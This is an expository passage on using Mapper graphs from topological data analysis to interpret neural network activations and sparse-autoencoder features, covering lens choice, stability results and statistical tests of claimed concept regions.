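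Three methods grouped the possessive pronouns "my", "your", "our", "her", "his" and "their" differently. In layer 4, the first two principal components mixed several of them together, and UMAP split the six words into five mostly separate clusters. Mapper put them in one connected component that branched into separate nodes for each word, so its graph reflected both what the words have in common and how they differ. A graph of animal words might similarly connect "dog" and "wolf" while giving each its own branch.

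With 20 intervals, Yan and colleagues found three categories of preposition in one component of the last layer. With 50, one category had separated from the others, and with 80, all three were nearly separate. So whether dogs and wolves occupy one region or two can depend on the number of intervals as well as on the model.

Yan and colleagues also compared BERT-base with ModernBERT, a newer model of the same type, on 27,504 words from the *CIA World Factbook*. They adjusted the width of the intervals so that each contained about the same number of points, as Rathore and colleagues had suggested in *TopoAct*. In the last layer of both models, "government" formed separate components for public finances and for politics. Neither model had been fine-tuned for this distinction, so a word can occupy several regions without labels to separate them.

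GPT-4o was not asked to explain loops, because earlier work had found that small loops in Mapper graphs can be artefacts. The loop of fur, ears and eyes in InceptionV1 has only six nodes, so it may be an artefact too.

Six researchers in language technology and related fields, all new to Mapper, tried the tool. They interpreted 26 parts of the graphs with GPT-4o's help. They accepted its explanation in 19 cases, rejected it in three, and remained undecided in two. The other two cases have no recorded verdict. Acceptance is weak evidence that an explanation is right, because in about half the cases the researcher had no clear idea of their own before reading it.

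One case shows the limits of both the consistency score and expert judgment. A participant compared two components containing the word "resource" and concluded that one concerned island countries and the other mainland countries. GPT-4o described one as "abundance or lack" and the other as "scarcity", which the participant considered almost the same. The consistency score was 0.92, and the participant warned that it could be misleading. When the participant reread the sentences, they found island countries in both components, so their first interpretation was also incomplete.

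### Graphs whose points are features

The online article *Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability* presents a graph of the features that OpenAI's sparse autoencoders learned from GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. Each node is a group of similar features, labelled with the words that most often activate them.

The graph comes from Cobalt, a program from the company BluelightAI that uses a variant of Mapper. The published description includes no lens and starts from a cover in a broader sense, meaning any collection of overlapping groups that together contain all the data. Standard Mapper uses a lens to produce such groups, but a program can also build them directly from the similarities between points. This variant apparently does the latter, so it needs no lens. The similarity measure and the size of the groups still affect the graph.

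According to the article, the graph compares features by cosine similarity. A comment below it adds that the graph uses correlations between the features' activations across a body of text. A notebook linked in that comment compares the autoencoder's direction vectors instead, and its graphs look slightly different. The article notes that two features can often be active together even though their directions are dissimilar. "Dog" and "barking" might share a node in a graph of correlations but not in a graph of directions. "Terrier" and "spaniel" might share a node only in the graph of directions if their directions are similar but few texts mention both. A claim that a feature lies "near" the dog feature therefore needs to specify the measure.

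One part of the graph forms a chain of three groups, all concerning relationships. The first contains phrases such as "attributed to" and "associated with", the second contains verbs such as "connect" and "belong", and the third contains phrases such as "in conjunction with" and "according to". The article interprets this as a progression from conceptual relationships to more explicit ones. The groups seem clearly related, judging by their words, but the progression is a looser interpretation. Asking people to order the groups without seeing the graph would test it.

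The comment describes a more practical discovery, a large group of features in the notebook's graph that respond to whichever token came before the current one. The automatic descriptions of these features were mostly wrong, presumably because each description was based on a single feature. Seeing the features together made the pattern easier to notice, much as GTDA's graph made the mislabelled cars easier to notice.

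The article also demonstrates commercial software, and it doesn't compare Cobalt's groups with those from an ordinary clustering method. Singh and Carlsson, two of Mapper's three inventors, had earlier co-founded Ayasdi, the company that made the program Goldfarb used. Rair and colleagues used KeplerMapper, a free Python library.

### Lighting up a node

A graph of features doesn't show which features respond to a particular text. A heat map adds this information by colouring each node according to the average activation of its features:

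h(v) = (1/|v|) Σ aⱼ(x)

Here x is the input, aⱼ(x) is the activation of feature j on that input, and the sum is over the |v| features in node v.

Suppose a node contains three features, for dog breeds, barking and leashes. On the sentence "The terrier barked at the gate", their activations are 6, 3 and 0, so the node's value is their mean, (6 + 3 + 0)/3 = 3. A node with features for taxes, invoices and banks would have a value of 0. On a color scale from blue (low) to red (high), the dog node would be red and the finance node blue.

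Activations of 9, 0 and 0 also average 3, so the average doesn't show how many features responded. Sparse autoencoders leave most features at zero on any given input, so large nodes tend to look inactive. If the dog node contained 27 more features, all at zero, its value would fall from 3 to 0.3. Features with typically high activations also affect the average more. Dividing each activation by that feature's usual maximum would help correct for this, and checking the individual values in any node with a high average would show which features responded.

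An autoencoder gives separate activations for each token, so a heat map for a whole sentence has to combine them, for instance by taking each feature's highest activation. To find the neighbourhood of dog features, one could average the heat maps for 100 sentences about dogs and subtract the average for the same sentences with "dog" replaced by "cat". Features for pets, feeding and grammar would then largely cancel out.

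The heat map connects the two meanings of "where the dog feature is" by showing which part of one space responds to an input from the other. Conversely, one could colour each node in a graph of texts by the average activation of a single dog feature. If activation were high in several separate regions, such as pet advice, dog shows and recipes for hot dogs, one direction would correspond to several regions of inputs.

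### Searching for features by name

A large autoencoder has too many features to inspect in one graph. In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore began with a list of concepts and looked only for matching features. One of their lists has 1,448 concepts in 53 categories, including "dog" and "cat" under animals. They searched about 65,000 features in each of 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B and kept a feature if its automatically generated description was similar enough in meaning to the concept's name.

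They then used ball mapper, another variant without a lens. It chooses some of the points as centres and draws a ball of fixed radius around each, so that every point is in at least one ball. Each ball becomes a node, and edges work as in standard Mapper. The default version shrinks the balls until no node has more than five features. If the model had 20 closely related dog features, they would fill at least four nodes, so the number of dog nodes in such a graph is a poor measure of how many kinds of dog the model distinguishes.

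A search for "fox" repeatedly returned features for Fox News rather than the animal. Their nearest neighbour in the same node was a "wolf" feature, which suggests that the Fox News direction isn't purely about television. Another node linked food to animals, with features for sugar, honey and bees. Features for food and for electronic devices were mixed in early layers and more clearly separated in later ones.

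All of this depends on the automatic descriptions, as the researchers acknowledge. Choosing directions by such descriptions worked poorly in Wu and colleagues' tests. A dog feature with a poor description would be missing from the graph. Selecting features by their activations on labelled dog sentences before drawing the graph would avoid this problem.

### Vectors between handwritten digits

*Concept Boundary Vectors* (Walker, 2024) applied Mapper to concept vectors instead of autoencoder features. The concepts are the ten handwritten digits in the MNIST data set, and the vectors come from a 64-dimensional layer of a small convolutional network. Each vector points from one digit to another, such as from 3 to 8, which gives 90 vectors.

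Walker compared two ways of making these vectors. The concept activation vector is the direction found by a linear probe. The boundary vector uses only activations near the border between two digits. The method pairs activations of one digit with close ones of the other, scales the difference within each pair to length 1, and finds the vector with the highest average cosine similarity to these differences. This vector points in the direction of their average.

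For Mapper, Walker used KeplerMapper with 11 intervals per lens dimension, but gives neither the lens nor the clustering rule. These are some of the clusters of boundary vectors:

| Vectors in the cluster | In common |
|---|---|
| 3 to 8, 5 to 8 | target |
| 1 to 9, 7 to 9 | target |
| 4 to 5, 7 to 5, 9 to 5 | target |
| 1 to 4, 1 to 7 | source |
| 6 to 3, 6 to 5 | source |
| 3 to 4, 5 to 4, 3 to 9 | no single digit throughout |

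Walker argues that vectors cluster when they describe similar changes, and some of these groups fit that idea. For example, turning a 3 or a 5 into an 8 means closing two gaps, and turning a 1 or a 7 into a 9 means adding a loop at the top.

But most of this pattern follows from subtraction. Suppose the averages of the ten digits are perpendicular vectors of length 1, so that no two digits are more alike than any others. The vector from digit b to digit a is then eₐ − e_b, with length √2. For two vectors with the same target, a, and different sources, b and c, the cosine is

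⟨eₐ − e_b, eₐ − e_c⟩ / 2 = 1/2

Two vectors with the same source also have a cosine of 1/2, while two with no digit in common have a cosine of 0. So vectors that share a target or a source are closer together even if the network treats all the digits as equally different.

Walker lists 21 distinct clusters of boundary vectors. The vectors share a target digit in 11 of them, a source digit in 9, and neither in one. For activation vectors, 15 of 19 clusters share a target or source. This pattern gives some support to Walker's view that the boundary clusters are more coherent, but it mostly reflects the shared digits. The informative part is which vectors group together among those that share a digit, such as those with 3 and 5 as sources and 8 as the target.

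Chains of edges can also connect quite different changes. For example, one node contains the vectors from 0 to 9 and from 8 to 9. It connects to a node with the vectors from 0 to 9 and from 6 to 9, which connects to one with the vectors from 6 to 9 and from 6 to 7. Each node shares one vector with the next, but the first and last have none in common.

The vectors from cat to dog, wolf to dog and fox to dog all contain the dog average, so they would also tend to gather in a "dog" neighbourhood, even if the network represented no special similarity between any of these animals. It would be more interesting if the wolf and fox vectors shared a node while the cat vector lay elsewhere, since subtraction alone would put all three equally far apart.

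## How far the result depends on the lens

Most of the pattern in Walker's graph of digit vectors came from how the vectors were built, and a lens can create patterns too. For each of the main published cases, the table lists the lens, whether it contained labels, and how the researchers checked the result.

| Study | Points | Lens | Labels in the lens | Structure reported | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
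| Goldfarb | Cat and dog pictures in VGG16 | Principal components | No | Groups of caged big cats and close-up Persians | Heat maps |
| *TopoAct* | Image patches in InceptionV1 | Norm | No | Forks between legs and faces and between birds and mammals, a loop of fur, ears and eyes | Principal components of surrounding vectors, for one fork |
| Purvine and colleagues | Image patches in ResNet-18 | Norm | No | Branches that follow the classes in late layers | Noisy images, other patches, other networks |
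| Liu and colleagues | Pictures in ResNet50 | Ten class probabilities | Yes, through training | Subgroups of springers, seven mislabelled cars | 100 retrained classifiers, for the cars |
| Rair and colleagues | Tweets in RoBERTa-Large | Six, including the line between class averages | In one of the six | Components in which the model gives a single answer | Other lenses, other models |
| *Explainable Mapper* | Words in BERT models | Norm | No | Paths and splits between meanings | Slightly altered sentences |
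| *TopoAlign* | Words in BERT-base and BERT-Tiny | Norm | No | Separation of the meanings of "like" | Accuracy on the same words |
| Walker | Vectors between digits | Not stated | Unknown | Groups that share a digit | A second kind of vector |

Five of the eight lenses use no labels, so they can't have sorted the points by concept. Liu and colleagues' springer probability is the closest to a dog lens. In most cases, the researchers recognized the structure by looking at the graph.

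The checks differ more than the lenses do. Only Rair and colleagues compared their labelled direction with random ones. None of the checks in the table involved shuffling the labels or moving activations along the lens to see how the network's output changed.

### When a small change of lens matters

*Structure and Stability of the 1-Dimensional Mapper* (Carrière and Oudot, 2015) shows which branches and loops of the Reeb graph survive in a Mapper graph. Each branch or loop has a span, the range of lens values it covers. A branch can disappear if its span fits inside one interval of the cover, and a loop can disappear if its span fits inside two neighbouring intervals.

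With only two intervals, Mapper would lose the loop in the noisy circle. The bottom and top arcs would overlap on both the left and the right, but Mapper draws only one edge between two clusters, even if they overlap in two places. The graph would therefore be two nodes joined by a line.

Carrière and Oudot also proved a limit on how much the graph can change when the lens does. For two lenses f and g with the same cover,

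d(M_f, M_g) ≤ max |f(x) − g(x)|

where the maximum is over all points x. The distance d compares the lists of branches and loops in the two graphs. It pairs them up and charges each pair for the difference between their spans. A feature without a partner costs the amount by which its span would have to change for the cover to miss it. The largest of these costs, under the best pairing, is d. So if no lens value changes by more than 0.1, a loop can vanish only if it was already within 0.1 of being too short to show up.

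The result is less reassuring about new branches, because even a tiny change of lens can add one. A small bump that extends past the end of an interval can become a separate node, so a branch of only one node is poor evidence of anything. Carrière and Oudot also describe a trade-off in how much the intervals overlap. Small overlaps capture more of the Reeb graph's features, while large ones help prevent false loops when the lens changes slightly.

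For a dog axis, the limit is usually too loose to help. Suppose two estimates of the axis, both of length 1, have a cosine of c. The two scores of an image at distance R from the average can then differ by up to R√(2 − 2c), which is 0.14R even when c = 0.99. If R is the largest such distance, the scores cover a range of at most 2R, and 40 intervals with 25% overlap are each at most 0.07R long. Two nearly identical axes could shift an image by about two interval lengths. Most images would move much less, but the theorem's limit covers the worst case.

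The distance d, like the persistence diagrams used to compare layers of ResNet-18, does not depend on which images are in each branch. The theorem also applies only to continuous shapes and to covers in which no more than two intervals overlap at any point, so it does not apply to Goldfarb's overlap of two thirds.

### Choosing the intervals from the data

*Statistical analysis and parameter selection for Mapper* (Carrière, Michel and Oudot, 2017) turns this theory into the following rule for choosing the settings for n data points once the lens is fixed.

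1. Draw a random subsample of n/(log n)^(1+β) points, where β is a small positive number. With 10,000 images and β = 0.001, this is about 1,100.
2. Find each data point's distance to the nearest member of the subsample. The largest of these distances is δ.
3. Link any two data points within δ of each other. The clusters of a slice are its connected groups.
4. Find V(δ), the largest difference in lens value between two linked points.
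5. Choose an overlap g between 1/3 and 1/2, and make each interval slightly longer than r = V(δ)/g.

Neighbouring intervals then overlap by just over V(δ), so no link can span the overlap. If a link did, its ends would lie in different slices with neither in the overlap, and Mapper could miss the connection. For the eight invented images, with δ set to 3 and an overlap of 40%, the intervals would be slightly longer than 5 on a score range of 6, so there would be only two.

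In practice, one would average δ over several subsamples, because a single subsample could be unrepresentative. Carrière and colleagues used 100 in their experiments. They also used a variant of Mapper that permits shorter intervals, which helped with their smaller data sets.

With a lens such as a dog axis, the values of two points never differ by more than the distance between the points. For such a lens, under certain conditions, the distance between the resulting graph and the true Reeb graph is at most r + 2δ. Carrière and colleagues show that, up to logarithmic factors, no other method has a better worst-case error. But the error shrinks only about as fast as (1/n)^(1/b), where n is the number of images and b is roughly the number of independent directions in which the data vary. Halving the error takes about four times as many images if b is 2, a thousand times as many if b is 10,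 and a million times as many if b is 20.

The rule also works less well in high dimensions. Suppose 10,000 activation vectors vary equally in all 512 directions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. Two typical vectors are about 32 apart, but the scores along any one axis span only about 8. To link every vector to the subsample, δ has to be so large that images with very different scores count as neighbours. V(δ)/g would then exceed the range of scores, leaving one slice. Real activations vary in fewer directions, so the problem should be milder, but r is still worth computing before relying on the rule.

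The guarantee assumes that the points lie on a smooth surface without noise. Outliers can distort the graph, and Carrière and colleagues had to remove some in one of their examples. Estimating the lens from data adds another error, equal to the largest difference between the estimated and true lens values. They show that this error doesn't slow convergence for principal components if b is at least 2. A dog axis estimated from a few labelled images could add a much larger error.

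*Statistical analysis of Mapper for stochastic and multivariate filters* extends the approach to lenses that assign several numbers to each point. When the quantities needed for one setting are hard to compute, the paper recommends the largest value that time and memory allow, so the graph's level of detail depends partly on the available computing resources.

Carrière and colleagues used the bootstrap to judge which branches and loops are real. They drew n points from the data with replacement, rebuilt the graph and measured its distance from the original. They repeated this 100 times and found the distance η such that 85% of the new graphs were within η of the original. A branch or loop counts as significant if its span is longer than 2η.

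With an eccentricity lens, the two arms in the data from the diabetes study's 145 people passed this bootstrap test. The rule also recovered a loop from 72 pictures of a duck taken from different angles, with the first principal component of the pixels as the lens. The loop is real, because the camera angle goes round in a circle, but it failed the test because there were too few pictures. Failing the bootstrap is therefore not evidence that a feature is false. Nobody had proved that the bootstrap is valid for Mapper, so passing it is not a firm guarantee either. A second method had a proof of validity, but its margins were still very wide with ten million points.

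All of this assumes that the lens measures the intended concept. If a dog axis mostly measures grass, the rule gives a better graph of how the images are arranged by grass.

### Measuring instability

*A numerical measure of the instability of Mapper-type algorithms* (Belchí, Brodzki and colleagues, 2019) measures how much a graph changes when the data are a different sample from the same source. The method tracks where each point goes, which the lists of branches and loops don't record.

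They describe a Mapper graph by the set of clusters F(x) that contains each point x. To compare two graphs, F and G, they match up the clusters within each slice as well as possible, then count the points whose sets still differ:

D(F, G) = min (number of points with F(x) ≠ G(x)) / n

The instability is the average of D over pairs of random samples. To estimate it, we can split the data into, say, ten parts and build ten graphs, each leaving out a different part. We then compare every pair of graphs on the points they share and average the results.

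Belchí and colleagues measured instability on 5,000 points from two noisy concentric circles, using 17 intervals with 35% overlap and DBSCAN with a varying radius. As the radius rose from 0.06 to 0.09, instability fell because small stray pieces disappeared from the graph. It jumped just above 0.1, where the inner circle lost detail, again around 0.32, where the inner circle disappeared from the graph, and again around 0.45, where the two circles began to merge. In a second test, they varied the number of intervals from 2 to 22 and the overlap from 2.5% to 50%, and found ridges of high instability where the inner circle's hole first appeared. They suggest choosing settings where instability is at a local minimum.

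A graph with low instability can still be uninformative. For example, if the joining distance is so large that every slice is a single cluster, the graph is always the same chain and its instability is zero. Belchí and colleagues argue that a better sign of real structure is a graph that becomes more complex while its instability rises only a little.

The measure can also miss a change in a small group. Suppose 40 dog images out of 10,000 form their own cluster in one graph but merge with a cluster of wolves in another. If nothing else changes, D is only 0.004, even though the second graph has no separate dog region. Averaging over the dog images alone would show the change.

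### Any graph at all

The main theorem of *Any Graph is a Mapper Graph* is that, for any given graph, some choice of lens and cover produces that graph as the Mapper graph of a data set, as long as the data set has at least as many points as the graph has edges and isolated nodes combined.

To prove this, we assign at least one data point to each edge of G and each isolated node. For each node, we define a slice that contains the points assigned to its edges, or to the node itself if it has no edges. We then treat every slice as one cluster. Two slices share a point exactly when an edge joins their nodes, so the Mapper graph is G.

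For example, a lens could assign a photograph of a dog to edge AB of a triangle, one of a truck to BC and one of a teapot to CA. Slice A then contains the dog and the teapot, slice B the dog and the truck, and slice C the truck and the teapot. Each pair of slices shares one photograph, so Mapper draws a loop. Any other three photographs would have given the same loop, whatever they showed.

In this version, the lens maps images to parts of the target graph, which nobody would do in practice. A second version uses a lens that gives each point three ordinary numbers, with a cover of convex regions in three-dimensional space. This lens can even be Lipschitz continuous, like a dog axis. According to the paper that proves the theorem, no program for computing the regions was known, but the theorem still shows that a smooth lens and a tidy-looking cover are not enough to make a graph trustworthy.

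The theorem allows any lens and cover, and involves no clustering. Most published graphs instead use one number per point as the lens, a row of equal intervals as the cover, and a clustering algorithm that depends on distances in the full space. If only neighbouring intervals overlap and every slice is one cluster, the graph can only be a chain, possibly with gaps. A fork or loop in such a graph must therefore come from the clustering, which depends on how the activation vectors are arranged within the slices. This prevents anyone from producing an arbitrary graph, though a fork or loop could still result from noise or a badly chosen joining distance.

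The construction also requires knowing the target graph in advance. Researchers who fix the norm as the lens before seeing any results can't choose a lens to get the graph they want, but those who try many lenses and covers and keep the graph with the best dog region can do so to some extent.

New data would not always reveal that a graph was engineered. *Any Graph is a Mapper Graph* shows that if the regions have some thickness, one can extend the lens to small balls around the original points, and adding new points inside those balls leaves the graph unchanged. Slightly brightened or cropped copies of the same photographs could therefore reproduce a meaningless graph, so a proper test needs different photographs.

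### Lenses chosen by optimisation

Little theory guides the choice of a lens by hand. *A Three Axis Evaluation Framework for Mapper Algorithms* lists as an open problem how to find lenses that are stable and also preserve the shape of the data. It also found that no version of Mapper was best on every data set and measure. One response is to select the lens automatically.

*Differentiable Mapper For Topological Optimization Of Data Representation* (Oulhaj, Carrière and Michel, 2024) tunes the lens by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. The user supplies a family of lenses f_θ, where θ is a list of adjustable numbers, and a loss, which is a score computed from the sizes of the branches and loops in the Mapper graph. For a linear lens on our 512-channel layer, θ would be the 512 coordinates of the direction w. The program adjusts θ step by step to minimize the loss.

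The difficulty is that a Mapper graph changes in jumps. A small change in θ usually leaves every point in its slice, so the graph stays the same and gives no hint about which way to adjust θ. Oulhaj and colleagues therefore make membership of a slice random near its ends. A point inside the interval always belongs to the slice, and a point at a distance t outside it belongs with probability

exp(1 − 1/(1 − (t/s)²))

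if t is less than a chosen margin s, and never otherwise. Halfway across the margin, the probability is about 0.72. Each θ now gives a probability for every possible graph, and the program minimizes the average loss, which changes smoothly. Under mild conditions, the process converges to a point where small adjustments no longer help, though a better lens may exist elsewhere.

Oulhaj and colleagues applied the method to three-dimensional shapes and to gene activity in single cells. They call automatic lens design an ill-posed problem because nothing in the data determines which lens is right. The user's choice of loss function determines the lens.

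If the loss rewards long branches, the finished graph will have long branches, so they are no longer evidence about the network. Trying random lenses until one shows a fork has the same problem. Suppose a random lens produces a convincing fork 5% of the time on data without one. If 100 such lenses behave independently, the chance that at least one produces a convincing fork is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Gradient descent over 512 numbers searches far more thoroughly than trying 100 random lenses.

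Labels can also influence the lens through the search for it. *Hotspot identification for Mapper graphs* samples random lenses and looks for groups of nodes with an unusual average value of some attribute, such as the survival of cancer patients. Each lens is generated without labels, but the labels are used to choose among them. Someone who draws 1,000 random axes and publishes the one with the clearest dog region has in effect used the dog labels to build the lens.

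One precaution is to optimise the lens on half of the images and build the graph from the other half. Another is to run the same optimisation on data without the structure, for example after shuffling each channel's values among the images. If the loss gets just as low on that data, the original graph shows only that the search can produce such structure, whether or not the activations contain it.

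*Cover Learning for Large-Scale Topology Representation* (2025) questions whether a suitable lens always exists and argues for learning the overlapping groups directly. It identifies only two earlier methods that don't need a lens from the user, ball mapper and Differentiable Mapper, and Differentiable Mapper still needs a family of lenses to search.

Babus and Nasrin work on a different task, training a model on Mapper's output while the lens, cover and clustering stay fixed. They turn each data set, such as one time series, into a complete Mapper construction with statistics attached to its clusters, and a neural network learns to predict a label from it. Training changes only this network, so it can't adjust the lens to produce a desired picture. Someone could still try several lenses and keep the one that gives the most accurate predictions, but that result would again need to be confirmed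 on fresh data.

Their test of the edges would be useful elsewhere. They compare predictions from the full graph with predictions from the same nodes without edges and with rearranged edges. If accuracy stays the same, the edges add nothing to the prediction. None of the image studies in the table ran this test on the edges between their clusters.

### Testing a claimed dog region

Suppose someone builds a graph with a dog axis and finds a connected group of nodes with at least 90% dogs. Before testing the group, they should write down this definition of a dog region, the settings they will try and the result that would count as failure.

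The photographs should be split into three separate sets: one to compute the axis, one to build the graph, and one to test the region. Each test image goes into the slice or slices that contain its dog score and joins the cluster of its nearest neighbour there. If no neighbour is within the joining distance, the image belongs to no cluster. The graph stays fixed, because adding images could link clusters that were separate. If 400 of 500 test images of dogs land in the region, along with 20 of 500 other images, the region captures 80% of the dogs, and about 95% of the images in it are dogs.

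Resampling tests whether the region depends on a few images. One could draw 90% of the images a hundred times, recompute the axis and the graph each time, and report how often a region appears that shares most of its images with the original region. The bootstrap for branches and loops doesn't test this, because a branch can persist even if the dog images in it move elsewhere in the graph.

A dog axis depends on the labels, so the axis should be recomputed and the graph rebuilt each time the labels are shuffled. Keeping the original axis would give the real labels an unfair advantage, since it was built to separate them. In Goldfarb's case, the graph could stay fixed because the lens contained no labels.

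If the network represents anything related to dogs, the real labels should easily give purer regions than shuffled ones. A harder test keeps the axis and graph fixed and shuffles labels only among images with nearly the same dog score. Each score level keeps the same number of dogs, so the shuffle preserves any purity that comes from the lens. If the real region is no purer than the shuffled ones, clustering added nothing, and sorting the images by dog score would have worked as well. When the highest slices contain only dogs, the shuffle changes nothing there, and their purity comes entirely from the lens.

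### Random axes

Comparing the dog axis with random axes tests whether the dog direction matters. In 512 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one. If we rotate the coordinates so that the fixed direction is the first axis, the cosine between the two is the first coordinate of a random unit vector. The squares of the vector's 512 coordinates add up to 1, and all the coordinates have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/512. The cosine itself averages zero, so its standard deviation is 1/√512, or about 0.044. About 95% of random directions have a cosine between −0.087 and 0.087 with the dog axis.

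It is tempting to conclude that random axes have nothing to do with dogs, but that would be true only if activations varied equally in every direction. The correlation between the images' scores on two axes w and u is

⟨w, Σu⟩ / √(⟨w, Σw⟩ ⟨u, Σu⟩)

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary in each direction and how the channels vary together. If the variation is equal in all directions, this is just the cosine. Otherwise, it can be much larger.

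Suppose the activations have 512 dimensions, with a variance of 512 along one direction and 1 along each of the others. A typical random axis has a coordinate of about ±1/√512 along the strong direction, which adds about 512 × 1/512 = 1 to the variance of its scores. The other 511 directions together add about 1 more, so the strong direction accounts for about half the variance. Scores on two such axes therefore correlate at about 0.5 or −0.5, even though the cosine between the axes is close to zero. If dogs differ from other images mainly along the strong direction, many random axes will partly separate dogs from the other images.

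The control therefore has to use the actual activations. One could draw 999 random axes, build a graph with each, and measure the best dog region in each graph the same way. Scores on different axes have different ranges, so using slices with equal numbers of images would keep the comparison fair. If 20 of the random axes produce a dog region at least as good as the dog axis does, the p-value is (20 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.021.

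The axes from the shuffled labels are a tougher control than uniformly random axes. Each is the difference between the averages of two random groups of images, so it tends to point along directions in which the images vary a lot. A real dog axis estimated from few images has the same tendency, but a uniformly random axis doesn't.

A dog axis may reveal a real region even if it does no better than random axes. A group of dogs that appears along most random axes is better evidence about the network than one that appears only with a labelled lens.

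### Changing the settings and the activations

The next test tries every combination of five numbers of intervals, four overlaps and five joining distances. A computer can run these 100 combinations overnight for a few thousand images. The result should be a map of the settings where the region appears and those where it doesn't. A region that appears in 60 neighbouring combinations is more believable than one that appears in 60 scattered ones. The same test should include the norm and the first few principal components as lenses, each with its own intervals. The rule of Carrière and colleagues can supply one combination chosen without looking at the picture.

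The remaining test changes the activations and runs the rest of the network. Adding a·w/‖w‖ to an activation vector raises its dog score by exactly a, so the image moves to a higher slice automatically, and that move is not evidence of anything. The test should measure whether the network's probability for the dog breeds rises, and whether it rises more than after equally large steps along random axes. A reasonable step is one standard deviation of the dog scores, because much larger steps can produce activations that no photograph would cause. Activations vary by different amounts in different directions, so the test should also try a step along each random axis of one standard deviation of the scores on that axis.

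The opposite change is to subtract f(x)·w/‖w‖, which sets every image's dog score to zero, its value at the average. If the network then confuses terriers with other animals but still recognizes trucks, it was using this direction to identify dogs. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues set a partial precedent by taking small steps in ResNet50. *Explainable Mapper* alters the input sentences rather than the model's computation.

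Even an axis that passes may mix dogs with grass, so it still needs the earlier check with replaced backgrounds.
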